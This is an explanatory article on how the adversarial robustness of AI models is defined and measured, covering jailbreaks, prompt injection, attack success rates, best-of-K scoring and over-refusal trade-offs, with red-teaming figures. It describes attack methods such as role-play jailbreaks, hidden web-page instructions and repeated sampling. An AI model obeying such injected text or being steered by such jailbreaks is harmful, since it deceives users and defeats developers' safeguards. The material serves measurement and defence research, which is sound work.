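# How the adversarial robustness of AI models is defined and measured

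## What an attack on a model is, and why resistance comes in degrees

Adversarial robustness is an AI model's resistance to inputs that someone has chosen in order to make it fail. By 2004, researchers had shown that spammers could get past simple email filters by padding a message with words typical of ordinary mail. About ten years later, others found the same weakness in the neural networks that had come to dominate image recognition. The field that studies such failures is called adversarial machine learning. Much of its recent work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, which gives people who want the answers a reason to attack the models.

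An attack is a deliberate change to a model's input meant to make the model do what its developer tried to prevent. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also counts tampering with training data or with the model's parameters as an attack. Only the narrower definition, limited to changes to the input, matters for measuring a model's robustness in use.

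### Adversarial examples in image classifiers

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is a modified input that makes a deployed classifier give a wrong label. The usual illustration is a stop sign with a few alterations to its surface. Any driver would still read it as "stop", but the classifier labels it a speed-limit sign.

A slight rotation or a change of light sometimes cancels an attack's effect, so an alteration that works on a stored photograph may fail on the road. Anyone who reports that an attack works therefore also has to say how reliably it does.

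### Why the same question can get two answers

Language models add an element of chance. A model of this kind reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, about four characters long on average. For every token *i* in its vocabulary it computes a score *z*ᵢ for how well that token would continue the text so far. Software then turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

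The model draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. The temperature *T* controls how random the draw is.

Suppose that at temperature 1 only two tokens have any real prospect of coming first in the reply to some request: one that opens a refusal, with probability 0.95, and one that opens an answer, with probability 0.05. Sent twenty times, the request gets an answer once on average. Halving the temperature squares both probabilities before rescaling them, and the answer's share drops to 0.0025 / 0.905, or about 0.3%. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, a procedure known as greedy decoding, and the refusal comes every time. (Real replies are messier, since a model can begin with a refusal and then comply.)

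Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often this happens. He sent 876 plainly worded harmful requests to four small open models, running each request 20 times per model, with five random seeds (the numbers that fix the sequence of random draws) at each of four temperatures. Another language model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label. One request for a copyrighted passage drew ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones. Much of the variation came from copyright-related requests, where the line between allowed and forbidden is unclear. Fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed for 89% of the 112 copyright-related requests, compared with 22% of requests about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm.

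Greedy decoding does not entirely remove the variation between runs. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), repeated greedy runs on a fixed set of prompts reproduced only 12% to 58% of the responses exactly. Servers process requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. A tiny rounding difference then changes one token, and the rest of the response diverges. The refusal verdict changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases, though the changes nearly cancelled out in the totals.

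Sampling can also change overall refusal and compliance rates. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, refused 86.0% of the requests it should refuse on one test under greedy decoding and 81.6% under random sampling. Larsen found that full compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0, possibly because sampling at high temperature produces less coherent text that doesn't answer the request. It is therefore unclear whether higher temperatures make models more or less likely to comply, and a refusal rate reported without its temperature is hard to compare with others.

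Responses to the same attack can also vary by chance. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) sampled 100 responses to one attack prompt from each of three models, and each model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. These three were chosen because their responses were mixed; the other models in the study gave mostly one kind of response. So for some pairs of model and prompt, whether the attack works is a matter of probability.

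### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an attack that gets a language model to comply with a request that its developer trained it to refuse or set up a filter to block. For example, a developer might train an AI homework tutor never to give finished answers. The tutor refuses when a pupil asks for the answer to question 4, but gives it when the pupil asks it to play a teacher preparing the answer key. Jailbreaks against commercial chatbots work the same way but seek more harmful output. A universal jailbreak is one attack that works across a wide range of forbidden requests to the same model. The teacher role-play would be universal if it worked for every question in the book.

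In a prompt injection, unlike a jailbreak, the attacker is someone other than the user, and the user is often the victim. The attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page, an email or a document. For example, a café might add white text on a white background to its website, telling any AI assistant to praise the lemon cake. Someone who asks an assistant to compare cafés then gets an answer that praises the cake. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, because they also use "prompt injection" for instructions that the user types in directly. They trace the weakness to the fact that language models receive instructions and data through one channel, with nothing that reliably marks the café's text as something to summarise rather than obey.

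Safeguards are all the measures that stop misuse of a deployed model. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI includes training the model to refuse, separate filters that screen prompts and responses, and monitoring of the model's reasoning before the user sees a reply. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) also describes account-level safeguards, which try to detect and ban malicious users. Testing the model alone can therefore give very different results from testing the whole deployed system.

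The base request is the forbidden request before the attack alters it, such as asking the homework tutor "What is the answer to question 4?" An attempt is one altered version sent to the tutor, together with the one response that comes back. The judge is the person or system that decides whether that response gives the answer away. Different judges can produce different results. When Larsen had two language models label the responses of one of his four models, the share of requests whose labels changed was 32% under one judge and 27.3% under the other.

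The last term is the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change, and what resources the attacker has. The pupil wants an answer, sees only the chat window, can change only the wording of messages, and has perhaps twenty minutes. Someone who has downloaded a model's parameters can compute which changes to the input are most damaging, set the temperature, and switch off any separate filter. NIST's taxonomy calls full knowledge of the system "white-box", minimal knowledge "black-box", and anything in between "grey-box". A robustness figure measured against the pupil is little evidence of how well the model would resist the person with the parameters.

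### Whether a failure exists, and how hard it is to reach

"Is this model robust?" can mean two things. One is whether any input the threat model allows makes the model fail, which has a yes or no answer. The other is how often, or how easily, attackers make the model fail, and that answer is a number.

Suppose two models each have a million possible inputs, and one fails on a single input while the other fails on half of them. Both can be broken, but an attacker who tries inputs at random, without repeating any, needs about 500,000 tries on average to break the first and about two to break the second. A rare failure can still be easy to find. If the single bad input has some recognizable feature, a clever attacker may find it in ten tries.

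When a language model samples at any temperature above zero, every token has a probability above zero. Unless the software discards unlikely tokens, a model on its own therefore has some tiny chance of producing any text in reply to any input, so a failure always exists. Asking whether a failure exists is informative only with a threshold, such as whether there is an input on which the model fails more than half the time.

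The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but the effort required varied. An expert needed 10 minutes to extract answers about biological misuse from one system and more than 7 hours to do so from another released six months later. FAR.AI measured resistance in dollars when it tested four leading models in July 2026, counting an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Its testers broke Grok 4.5 in every domain for $58. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with their tools would cost over $14,000. FAR.AI adds that this is "not a certificate of safety". Although one working attack is enough to prove that a failure exists, failed attacks can't rule out that another attack would succeed.

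In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem to try to prove that for any set of guardrails, some prompt will evade them. He notes that the proof doesn't show how to construct such a prompt, so it doesn't establish how common these prompts are or how easy they are to find. The proof also seems to establish less than he concludes. It relies on the guardrails being unable to verify a statement about the length of the shortest program that outputs a given prompt, but a filter can block a prompt without verifying that statement. A filter that blocks every prompt lets no harmful one through, so the conclusion cannot hold for all guardrails without some further condition, such as a requirement that they let ordinary requests pass. The record of broken systems is a better reason to expect that a successful attack on a given model exists.

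If nearly every model can be broken, it is more useful to know how hard a model is to break than whether it can be broken. An attack that takes seven hours of expert work will stop many people who could manage one that takes ten minutes. But once one person has done that work, others may be able to reuse it. The 10-minute break in the Institute's test used a vulnerability that was already public. The protection a model gets from being hard to break therefore depends on whether attacks spread and how quickly the developer blocks them.

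An average can also hide where the failures are. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) tested variations on prompts that two OpenAI models had refused. GPT-4o complied fully with 3.38% of the variations and GPT-4.1 with 3.58%. But the outcome never changed for most of the original prompts, and neither model complied at all with requests for executable malware. The failures came from a minority of prompts, where the rate was well above the average.

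### Noise, unfamiliar data and plain requests

Stability under random noise is different from resistance to attack, because an attacker chooses which alteration to make. Suppose that 999 of 1,000 small alterations to an image leave its label unchanged. The classifier is 99.9% stable under random alteration, but an attacker who can find the remaining alteration will use it every time. The two properties can still be linked under restrictive assumptions. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) defines a score *R* as the expected probability that a model's decision survives small changes to the input, and proves that vulnerability to localized attacks is at most 1 − *R*, so a score of 0.9 would cap it at 0.1. For other attacks, the paper offers only a model fitted to data.

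A classifier trained on photographs taken in summer may do badly in snow, even though nobody is attacking it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats this kind of failure, poor generalisation beyond the training data, as a separate problem from failure under attack. The two overlap, since many jailbreaks work by putting a request in a form that the safety training did not cover. But NIST's taxonomy notes that adversarial examples may also look just like the training data, so a model that handles unfamiliar data well can still be open to attack. The taxonomy associates accuracy with average-case performance and robustness with worst-case performance.

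Another property is a model's willingness to refuse a plainly stated harmful request. Larsen's 876 requests tested this without any attack. The UK AI Security Institute found that some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separates this property from resistance to attacks, putting challenging prompts under "Model Safety" and jailbreaks and prompt injection under "Robustness".

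The difference persists even when every prompt is an attack, because a model can answer an adversarial prompt without giving the attacker anything harmful. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compares two versions of one model. Under an automated search that adapts to the model's replies, attacks succeeded on 8.75% of prompts against the newer version, Fable 5.1, and on 5.02% against Fable 5. Most of this gap arose because Fable 5.1 answered more of the prompts: 76.4% of matched adversarial prompts, compared with 56.1% for Fable 5. Among the prompts that each version answered, the success rates were closer, at 12.1% and 9.7%. With attacks based on persuasion, the gap remained among answered prompts too, and the researchers concluded that robustness to those attacks had really declined.

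## Robustness as the share of attacks blocked

Figures such as the 8.75% for Fable 5.1 and the 5.02% for Fable 5 are attack success rates. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts, or of base requests, on which the judge decides that an attack succeeded. The block rate is one minus the ASR, counted in the same unit:

ASR = successes / total counted

block rate = 1 − ASR

One test can produce different rates depending on whether testers count attempts or questions. Suppose testers put 20 questions to the homework tutor, each in five altered versions, and 8 of the 100 attempts get an answer. If those 8 successes come from 4 of the questions, the ASR is 8% by attempt but 20% by question, and the block rate is 92% or 80%.

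*Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reports a larger gap between two success rates for the same attacks. Contestants on a public platform run by the security company Gray Swan attacked 50 AI agents, which are models that use tools and act on a user's behalf. The paper gives the result both as a 100% attack success rate and as one policy violation in every 25 chats, which is 4%. The 100% must therefore be counted over a larger unit than the chat, such as the agent.

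Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the term "attack success rate" is misleading, because jailbreak studies generally measure the share of goals (base requests) met rather than the share of attacks that work. They also found that published definitions are often ambiguous and that researchers often leave the calculation out of the code they release.

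### The true rate and the reported rate

A tester tries a limited list of requests, but readers usually want to know how the model would do on requests nobody tested. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore borrow the statistical distinction between an estimand, which is the true quantity a study is trying to learn, and an estimate, which is the number the study produces, in this case the reported attack success rate (ASR).

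To fix the estimand, they specify a threat model with three parts. The goal distribution 𝒟 sets out which base requests matter and how much weight each one gets. The success criterion *s* equals 1 if a response really is the kind of failure in question and 0 if it isn't. The conditions *C* cover the attacker's method, information and resources. If the attacker makes one attempt per request, the true success probability is

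α = Pr[ *s*(*L*(τ(*P*)); *P*) = 1 ], with *P* drawn from 𝒟

Here *P* is a base request, τ(*P*) is the version that the attack produces, and *L*(τ(*P*)) is the model's response to it. The tester has only *n* requests and a judge *J* in place of the perfect criterion, and so reports

ASR = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *J*(*L*(τ(*P*ᵢ)); *P*ᵢ)

For the homework tutor, 𝒟 might be all the questions that pupils bring in a school year, and *s* might be a teacher's judgment of whether the reply gives the answer away. The tester might have 50 questions from one chapter and a program that searches each reply for the right number. If the program finds the number in 7 replies, the ASR is 14%. The true rate could differ because 50 is a small sample, because that chapter is unusually easy to attack, or because the program misses answers written out in words. Testing more questions from the same chapter would fix only the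 first of these problems.

The estimate also depends on the attacks the tester chose. Maloyan treats 1 − ASR as a measure of robustness, arguing that ASR is a consistent estimator of a model's vulnerability to a fixed family of attacks. A consistent estimator approaches the true value as the number of tests grows. Attacks outside the family don't enter the calculation. Under the thesis's assumptions, 1 − ASR approaches a value at least as high as *R*, the score described earlier for stability under small changes, so a block rate may exceed *R* even after unlimited testing.

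### When two rates can be compared

Suppose a new jailbreak method succeeds on 65% of requests and an older one on 40%. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this with a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on standard care. These numbers describe the patients in the trial. The claim that the treatment would help other patients is an inference, and it needs a large enough trial. With 20 patients in each group, the gap would be 13 survivors against 8, which could well be due to chance. Calling the treatment superior is an evaluation, which also depends on whether three-year survival is the right measure, since side effects and cost matter too. Concluding from two attack success rates that one model is safer than another involves the same kinds of inference and evaluation.

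The researchers' first condition for comparing rates is conceptual coherence, which means that the rates must estimate comparable quantities. Doctors would reject a trial that compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, however many patients it had. The researchers found a similar mismatch in a published comparison, which scored one jailbreak method on a single response per request and the other on the best of 392 responses.

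Comparisons between topics can mislead in a similar way. If a model complies with 30% of requests about adult content and 10% of requests about crime, the testers may have written easier requests about adult content. The comparison makes sense if both sets reflect what users send, because the two rates then describe how often the model complies in practice.

The other condition is measurement validity: each reported rate must accurately measure its estimand. A clinical trial would fail this condition if many of its patients had never had the disease. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar problem in a study by Chu and colleagues, who wrote 160 supposedly forbidden requests, ten for each of 16 categories in companies' usage policies. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Depending on the model, 31% to 52% of the requests succeeded without any attack, and in some categories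 the figure was above 80%.

The ten requests about political activity had the same defect. Complying would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. Most asked whether the model could do something rather than telling it to do it. High success rates on requests like these are poor evidence of a failure to enforce the policy, which is how Chu and colleagues interpreted the rates above 80% they reported in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

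Using the same test on two models doesn't guarantee that their attack success rates (ASRs) are comparable. The judge may misgrade one model's responses more often than the other's. A developer may also have trained the newer model on the test's own requests, which can lower its ASR without making it more robust to other attacks. Rates from different tests can sometimes be comparable. For example, a system deployed in Canada needs separate test requests in English and French, but testers can apply one definition of harm to both.

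A measurement can also be accurate but useless. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining failure as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". A tester could count such responses without error and learn nothing about safety.

### Ten attacks on ten requests

Suppose testers with well-chosen requests and a perfect judge try ten attacks on each of ten requests, for 100 attempts per model. Against model A, one attack works on all ten requests and the other nine never work. Against model B, each attack works on exactly one request, and no two work on the same one. Against model C, all ten attacks work on the same request and none works on any other. Ten attempts succeed against each model, so all three have a block rate of 90%.

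| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts blocked | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Requests that survive all ten attacks | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Success rate of the most effective attack | 100% | 10% | 10% |

The number of surviving requests matters most when an attacker wants one particular answer and has time to try everything on the list. Someone who wants an answer to request 7 will eventually get it from model A or model B, but not from model C.

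The success rate of the most effective attack matters most when attacks spread or when the concern is a universal jailbreak. If someone posts online the one attack that works on model A, every reader can get answers to all ten requests. The best attack on model B or model C gets an answer to only one.

The share of attempts blocked is a suitable measure when an attacker doesn't know which attack will work and gets only one try, perhaps because the developer bans accounts after the first suspicious message. It also helps a developer predict the number of breaks. If real attackers used the same mix of attacks and requests as the testers, 10,000 attempts would produce about 1,000 breaks on any of the three models.

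The models also need different repairs. Blocking the single working attack on model A removes all ten breaks, while blocking one attack on model B removes only one. For model C, a developer would start with request 4. The model may be badly trained on that subject, or the request may be one it has no reason to refuse, like the one about dating apps.

Testers can also change the block rate without changing the model. If they add ten attacks that never work, there are 200 attempts and still ten successes, so the block rate rises to 95%. The other two rows of the table stay the same in this case, but a longer list can change them too, because each added attack is another chance to break a surviving request or beat the best attack so far. A fair comparison therefore needs lists of similar size and quality.

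Luck can also inflate the measured success rate of the most effective attack. Suppose ten attacks each have a true success rate of 10%, and testers try each of them once on ten requests. If the outcomes are independent, there is a 52% chance that at least one attack will succeed on three or more requests. A tester who reports that attack as 30% effective has overstated its true success rate. Trying it on new requests would give a fairer figure, so Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the success rate on requests used to develop or select an attack from the rate on new ones.

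Testers could avoid much of this trouble by publishing the outcome of every attempt, so that readers could calculate whichever number they needed. The same researchers warn that correcting a published rate afterwards is often impossible unless the testers kept very detailed records.

All three rows of the table give every break the same weight. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, to grade jailbreaks by severity. A jailbreak's grade would depend on how much capability the attacker gains, how broad its scope is and how easy it is to deploy. The scheme is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws. With such grades, one break that gives real help with a weapon could count for more than many that produce only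 rude jokes.

### A model that refuses everything

A model that refuses every request blocks 100% of attacks, whichever unit the testers use, but it is useless because it also refuses 100% of harmless requests. A block rate therefore needs to be reported with a false-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the model or its filters refuse.

Small changes in the false-refusal rate can affect many people, because most users aren't attackers. Suppose the homework tutor receives 10,000 messages a day, of which 50 are attacks. A new filter raises the block rate from 90% to 96% and the false-refusal rate from 1% to 2%. It stops three more attacks a day but refuses about 100 more ordinary questions from pupils. That wouldn't be worth it if the attackers want homework answers, but it might be if they want help with a biological weapon.

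Some tests combine the two rates into one score. The AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index in *Toward a safer future* (2026) on December 1, 2026. It tests each model on harmful and harmless requests about the same types of harm, so a model that refuses every request mentioning hacking does well on the harmful requests and badly on the harmless ones. The index combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the compliance rate on harmless ones in a "refusal-weighted mean", which gives refusals more weight because the harms are serious.

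A simple version of such a score would be

score = *w* × (refusal rate on harmful requests) + (1 − *w*) × (compliance rate on harmless requests)

If the weight *w* is, for example, two thirds, a model that refuses everything scores 67 out of 100, and one that answers everything scores 33. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 90% of harmless ones scores 90. The combined score therefore no longer ranks the model that refuses everything first, though 67 still seems too high for a useless model. A weighted harmonic mean would give it a score of 0, because that mean falls to zero when either rate does.

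Very different models can also get the same score. With the same weight, a model that refuses 95% of harmful requests but answers only 60% of harmless ones scores 83.3, and so does a model that refuses 80% and answers 90%. A hospital and a biology laboratory might reasonably choose differently between them, but they would need to see both rates.

Artificial Analysis builds the index from five tests. Four are adapted from public ones, and the company wrote the fifth to check whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, and leaves out areas such as bias and ideological preference, where the right response is a matter of judgement. This should help it avoid the problem with Chu and colleagues' requests.

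The company tests proprietary models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without separate safety filters, to copy what a motivated attacker would face in each case. The scores can be used to compare models under those conditions, but a gap between an open model and a proprietary one may come from the filters rather than the models' training.

Contests can look for false refusals too. Gray Swan's *agent red teaming* competition set aside $10,000 for over-refusals, its term for false refusals, with $500 for each of the 20 participants who submitted the most valid and distinct examples. (Red teaming is testing in which people or programs play the part of the attacker.)

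### Current figures from Gray Swan

In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gave figures for 54 models on chemical and biological misuse. The figures are the percentage of jailbreak attempts that succeeded, so lower is better. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the rate was 1.4% for attempts seeking help with chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, the rates were 5.7% and 6.2%.

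Chemical misuse attacks succeeded about four times as often against one model as against the other, although the block rates, 94.3% and 98.6%, look close. In 1,000 attempts, about 57 would succeed against the first model and 14 against the second. For biological misuse, the success rates differ by a factor of about two. When most attacks fail, the success rate shows the difference between models more clearly than the block rate does.

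Comparing the two models on the same benchmark is safer than comparing one model's results across benchmarks. GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical rate is about half its biological rate, perhaps only because the biological requests or attacks were harder to block. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, which removes one common cause of misleadingly low rates.

Many of the attacks come from the Arena, the company's series of public contests. The success rate depends heavily on whether it is calculated per tester or per attempt. In one set of totals on the tracker, 1,179 of 4,508 testers (26%) broke at least one model, while 157,308 of about 5.7 million attempts (2.8%) succeeded.

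These totals probably describe Hazard Hunt November '26, a contest that ran from November 16 to 27, because Gray Swan shows them directly below its entry for that contest. However, the totals cover 26 models, and the contest's chart shows 24. The totals can't cover all 19 contests held since September 2024, which together tested 147 models. They also can't describe the first contest, for which Gray Swan (2024) counted 631 participants and 25 models.

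The two percentages are consistent only if success was very uneven across testers. If every attempt had the same independent 2.8% chance of success, a tester who made 100 attempts would have a 94% chance of at least one break. The average tester made more than 1,200 attempts, yet 74% of testers never broke anything. Many of those 74% must have made few attempts or had a much lower chance of success on each one. The testers who succeeded averaged 133 breaks each.

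Neither percentage shows how often a typical attacker would break a typical model. The 26% includes people who broke only the weakest of the 26 models, so the share who could break a particular model may be far lower. The 2.8% counts every user message as an attempt, so a conversation that succeeds on its tenth message adds one success and nine failures. It is also an average over whoever entered the contest, weighted towards those who sent the most messages.

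The people who enter a red teaming contest can change from year to year. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the company's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, thinks fewer people are now both able and willing to attack leading models. The tests have moved from chatbots to agents, which take more technical skill to attack. Fredrikson also thinks the models have become much more robust since 2024. Having fewer capable attackers and having more robust models would both lower the break rate, so a fall between two contests can't be attributed to improved robustness alone.

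Gray Swan also has commercial ties to the companies whose models it ranks. According to Kahn, it helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release, and Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes for a contest that began in October 2026.

### What the measure is good for

Despite these difficulties, the share of attacks blocked is a practical measure. Once testers have a list of attacks and an automated judge, testing another model takes little more than sending the prompts and scoring the responses. They can run the same list on every new release to see whether anything has become worse.

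The measure also shows how much robustness differs among models that can all be broken. In Hazard Hunt November '26, attacks succeeded on 0.3% of attempts against GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest model to break, and on 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest.

The share of attacks blocked can also show the effect of a new defence. Maloyan attacked a small language model that was grading other models' answers, and manipulated its verdict in up to 73.8% of cases. When seven different models voted on the verdict instead, the rate fell to 19.3%.

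Chouldechova and colleagues accept that some red teaming does not need to measure the rate of bad behaviour. It can serve as an "existence proof", in which testers only look for examples, including kinds of bad behaviour that nobody had anticipated. A new kind of failure can be worth knowing about even if it took ten thousand attempts to find.

Testers who want to find weaknesses do best to follow hunches, drop attacks that seem unpromising and concentrate on whatever looks weak. The resulting attempts are a poor sample for estimating a success rate, because the mix of requests and attacks shifts with every discovery. If the testers divide their successes by their attempts, the result depends heavily on when they chose to stop. To make rates comparable, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining what counts as success and which requests matter, and checking the judge's accuracy separately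 for each model and each type of attack.

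## How repeated attempts change the measured rate

An attacker whose first attempt fails can usually try again. Testers allow for this with a scoring rule called best of K, which counts a base request as broken if at least one of K attempts succeeds. Raising K can turn a low success rate into a high one without any change to the model or the attack.

### The chance of at least one success

Suppose that each attempt on a request succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and K attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

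1 − (1 − *p*)^K

If the homework tutor gives away the answer to question 4 on 1% of attempts, a pupil who makes 10 attempts has a 9.6% chance of getting it. With 100 attempts the chance is 63%, and with 500 it is 99.3%. If the rate per attempt is exactly zero, the pupil never gets the answer.

A test covers many requests, and *p* usually differs between them. The best-of-K success rate, written ASR@K, is the average over all *n* requests:

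ASR@K = (1/*n*) Σᵢ [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^K]

Using the average *p* in the first formula gives a result that is too high whenever *p* varies between requests and K is more than 1. Attacks on requests with a high *p* succeed early, and later successes on the same requests add nothing to the score.

Suppose a test has 100 requests. For 90 of them *p* is zero, for eight it is 1%, and for two it is 20%. The average *p* is 0.48%.

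| Attempts per request | Expected breaks among the eight | Expected breaks among the two | Success rate | Success rate if every *p* were 0.48% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 0.76 | 1.79 | 2.6% | 4.7% |
| 100 | 5.07 | 2.00 | 7.1% | 38% |
| 1,000 | 8.00 | 2.00 | 10.0% | 99% |

Testers could call this model 99.5%, 93% or 90% robust, depending on whether they made 1, 100 or 1,000 attempts per request. The rate barely changes after 1,000 attempts, because attacks never succeed on the other 90 requests. If a model had the same one-attempt rate but the same *p* for every request, attacks would succeed on almost every request within 1,000 attempts.

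The same effect appeared when Gray Swan attacked Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, with strong prompt injections. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had had a 4.7% chance of success in every case, the rates would have been about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100.

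For the next version, Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reported an attack success rate of 17.8% on one attempt when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have reached 98% after twenty attempts. Some cases must therefore have been far harder to break than the one-attempt rate suggests.

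### Comparing 392 responses with one

Huang and colleagues made the mismatched comparison mentioned earlier, between one response and the best of 392. Their method, Generation Exploitation, leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control random sampling. They compared it with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which computes a string of characters to add to the request. On Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, they reported success rates of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG.

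Chouldechova and colleagues worked out how Huang and colleagues had measured each success rate. For GCG, Huang and colleagues ran 500 optimisation steps on each request and then sampled one response to the final version. For their own method, they sampled 392 responses per request, eight under each of 49 settings. A scoring model chose the most promising response, and the judge graded that one.

A request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 responses. The two rates therefore measure different things, and the gap between them can't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison that also gives GCG 392 tries, using the versions of the request it produced as it ran.

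One possible objection to best-of-K scoring is that a real attacker has to recognise the successful response among the failures. In Huang and colleagues' study, the scoring model made that choice. When Chouldechova and colleagues let the judge choose instead, the success rate was only modestly higher, so at least in this case choosing the right response was not much of an obstacle.

They then tested whether the sampling settings made the models easier to break. Using the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat and the original study's 100 requests, they sampled 49 responses to each request under each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single response stayed near 0.2 under most settings and changed only at the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature.

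This happened because, at higher temperatures, *p* fell for many requests but rose slightly for more of the requests where it had been near zero. Such a change can greatly raise the best-of-49 rate while leaving the one-response rate the same. Suppose that at a low temperature, two of ten requests always succeed and the other eight never do. Both rates are then 20%. At a higher temperature, *p* is 80% for the first two requests and 5% for the other eight. The one-response rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is 94%.

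Chouldechova and colleagues also checked how often an attacker could succeed without any jailbreak. Chu and colleagues (see the previous section) had compared 17 jailbreak methods by the best of about 50 attempts, but their baseline for each model was a single response to the unaltered request. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline success rate was 0.31. The best method reached 0.88, and most of the others were below 0.6.

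When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests to that model 50 times each, unaltered and at temperature 2.0, the success rate was 0.83. They used a different judge, so the small gap between 0.83 and 0.88 means little, and the doubtful requests probably raised both numbers. The result still undermines the original comparison, because most of the best method's apparent advantage could have come from its extra attempts. They recommend that anyone who reports a best-of-K rate for a new jailbreak show that it is higher than the rate from sending the unaltered request K times.

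### Why success often follows a power law

As the number of attempts K grows, the share of requests that remain unbroken often falls as a power law, in proportion to K^(−*b*) for some constant *b*. Hughes, Price and colleagues observed this pattern across several models in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024). If *b* is 0.5 and 40% of requests remain unbroken after 100 attempts, about 13% remain unbroken after 1,000 and 4% after 10,000.

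The pattern is surprising because the chance that any single request fails on every attempt falls exponentially, which is much faster. At *p* = 1%, that chance drops from 37% after 100 attempts to 0.004% after 1,000. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed that both patterns occur in the same jailbreaking data. Each request followed an exponential curve, while the average over requests generally followed a power law.

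The reason is that a set of requests usually includes some with a very small *p*. After K attempts, most requests with *p* well above 1/K have broken and most with *p* well below 1/K have not, so the unbroken share is roughly the share with *p* below 1/K. If the share with *p* below any small value *x* is proportional to *x*^*b*, the unbroken share is proportional to K^(−*b*).

The full calculation starts from the density of *p*, which describes how thickly requests are spread around each value. Suppose that near zero the density is *C p*^(*b*−1), where *C* is a constant. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)^K is close to exp(−K*p*), so for large K

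unbroken share ≈ ∫ *C p*^(*b*−1) exp(−K*p*) d*p* = *C* Γ(*b*) K^(−*b*)

Γ is the gamma function, which gives a fixed number for any given *b*. The K^(−*b*) comes from substituting *u* = K*p* in the integral. In the simplest case, *p* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so *b* is 1 and the unbroken share is exactly 1/(K + 1). Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions, if the average follows a power law, the density of *p* near zero must have this form.

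Their account also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception, with an unbroken share that fell faster than any power law. Every request to that model broke within the testers' budget, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the decline.

### Predicting the rate at a larger budget

Testers can use the spread of *p* to predict what would happen with more attempts than they can afford. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that *p* follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Near zero, this distribution has the form that produces a power law, with α in the place of *b*. After *n* attempts on each request, the predicted rate at a larger number *N* is

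ASR@*N* ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@*n*) × (*n*/*N*)^α

If 80% of requests have broken after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the formula predicts that 92% will have broken after 1,000. A larger α means faster growth from the same starting point. (Feng and colleagues say the reverse in one passage, which contradicts their formula.)

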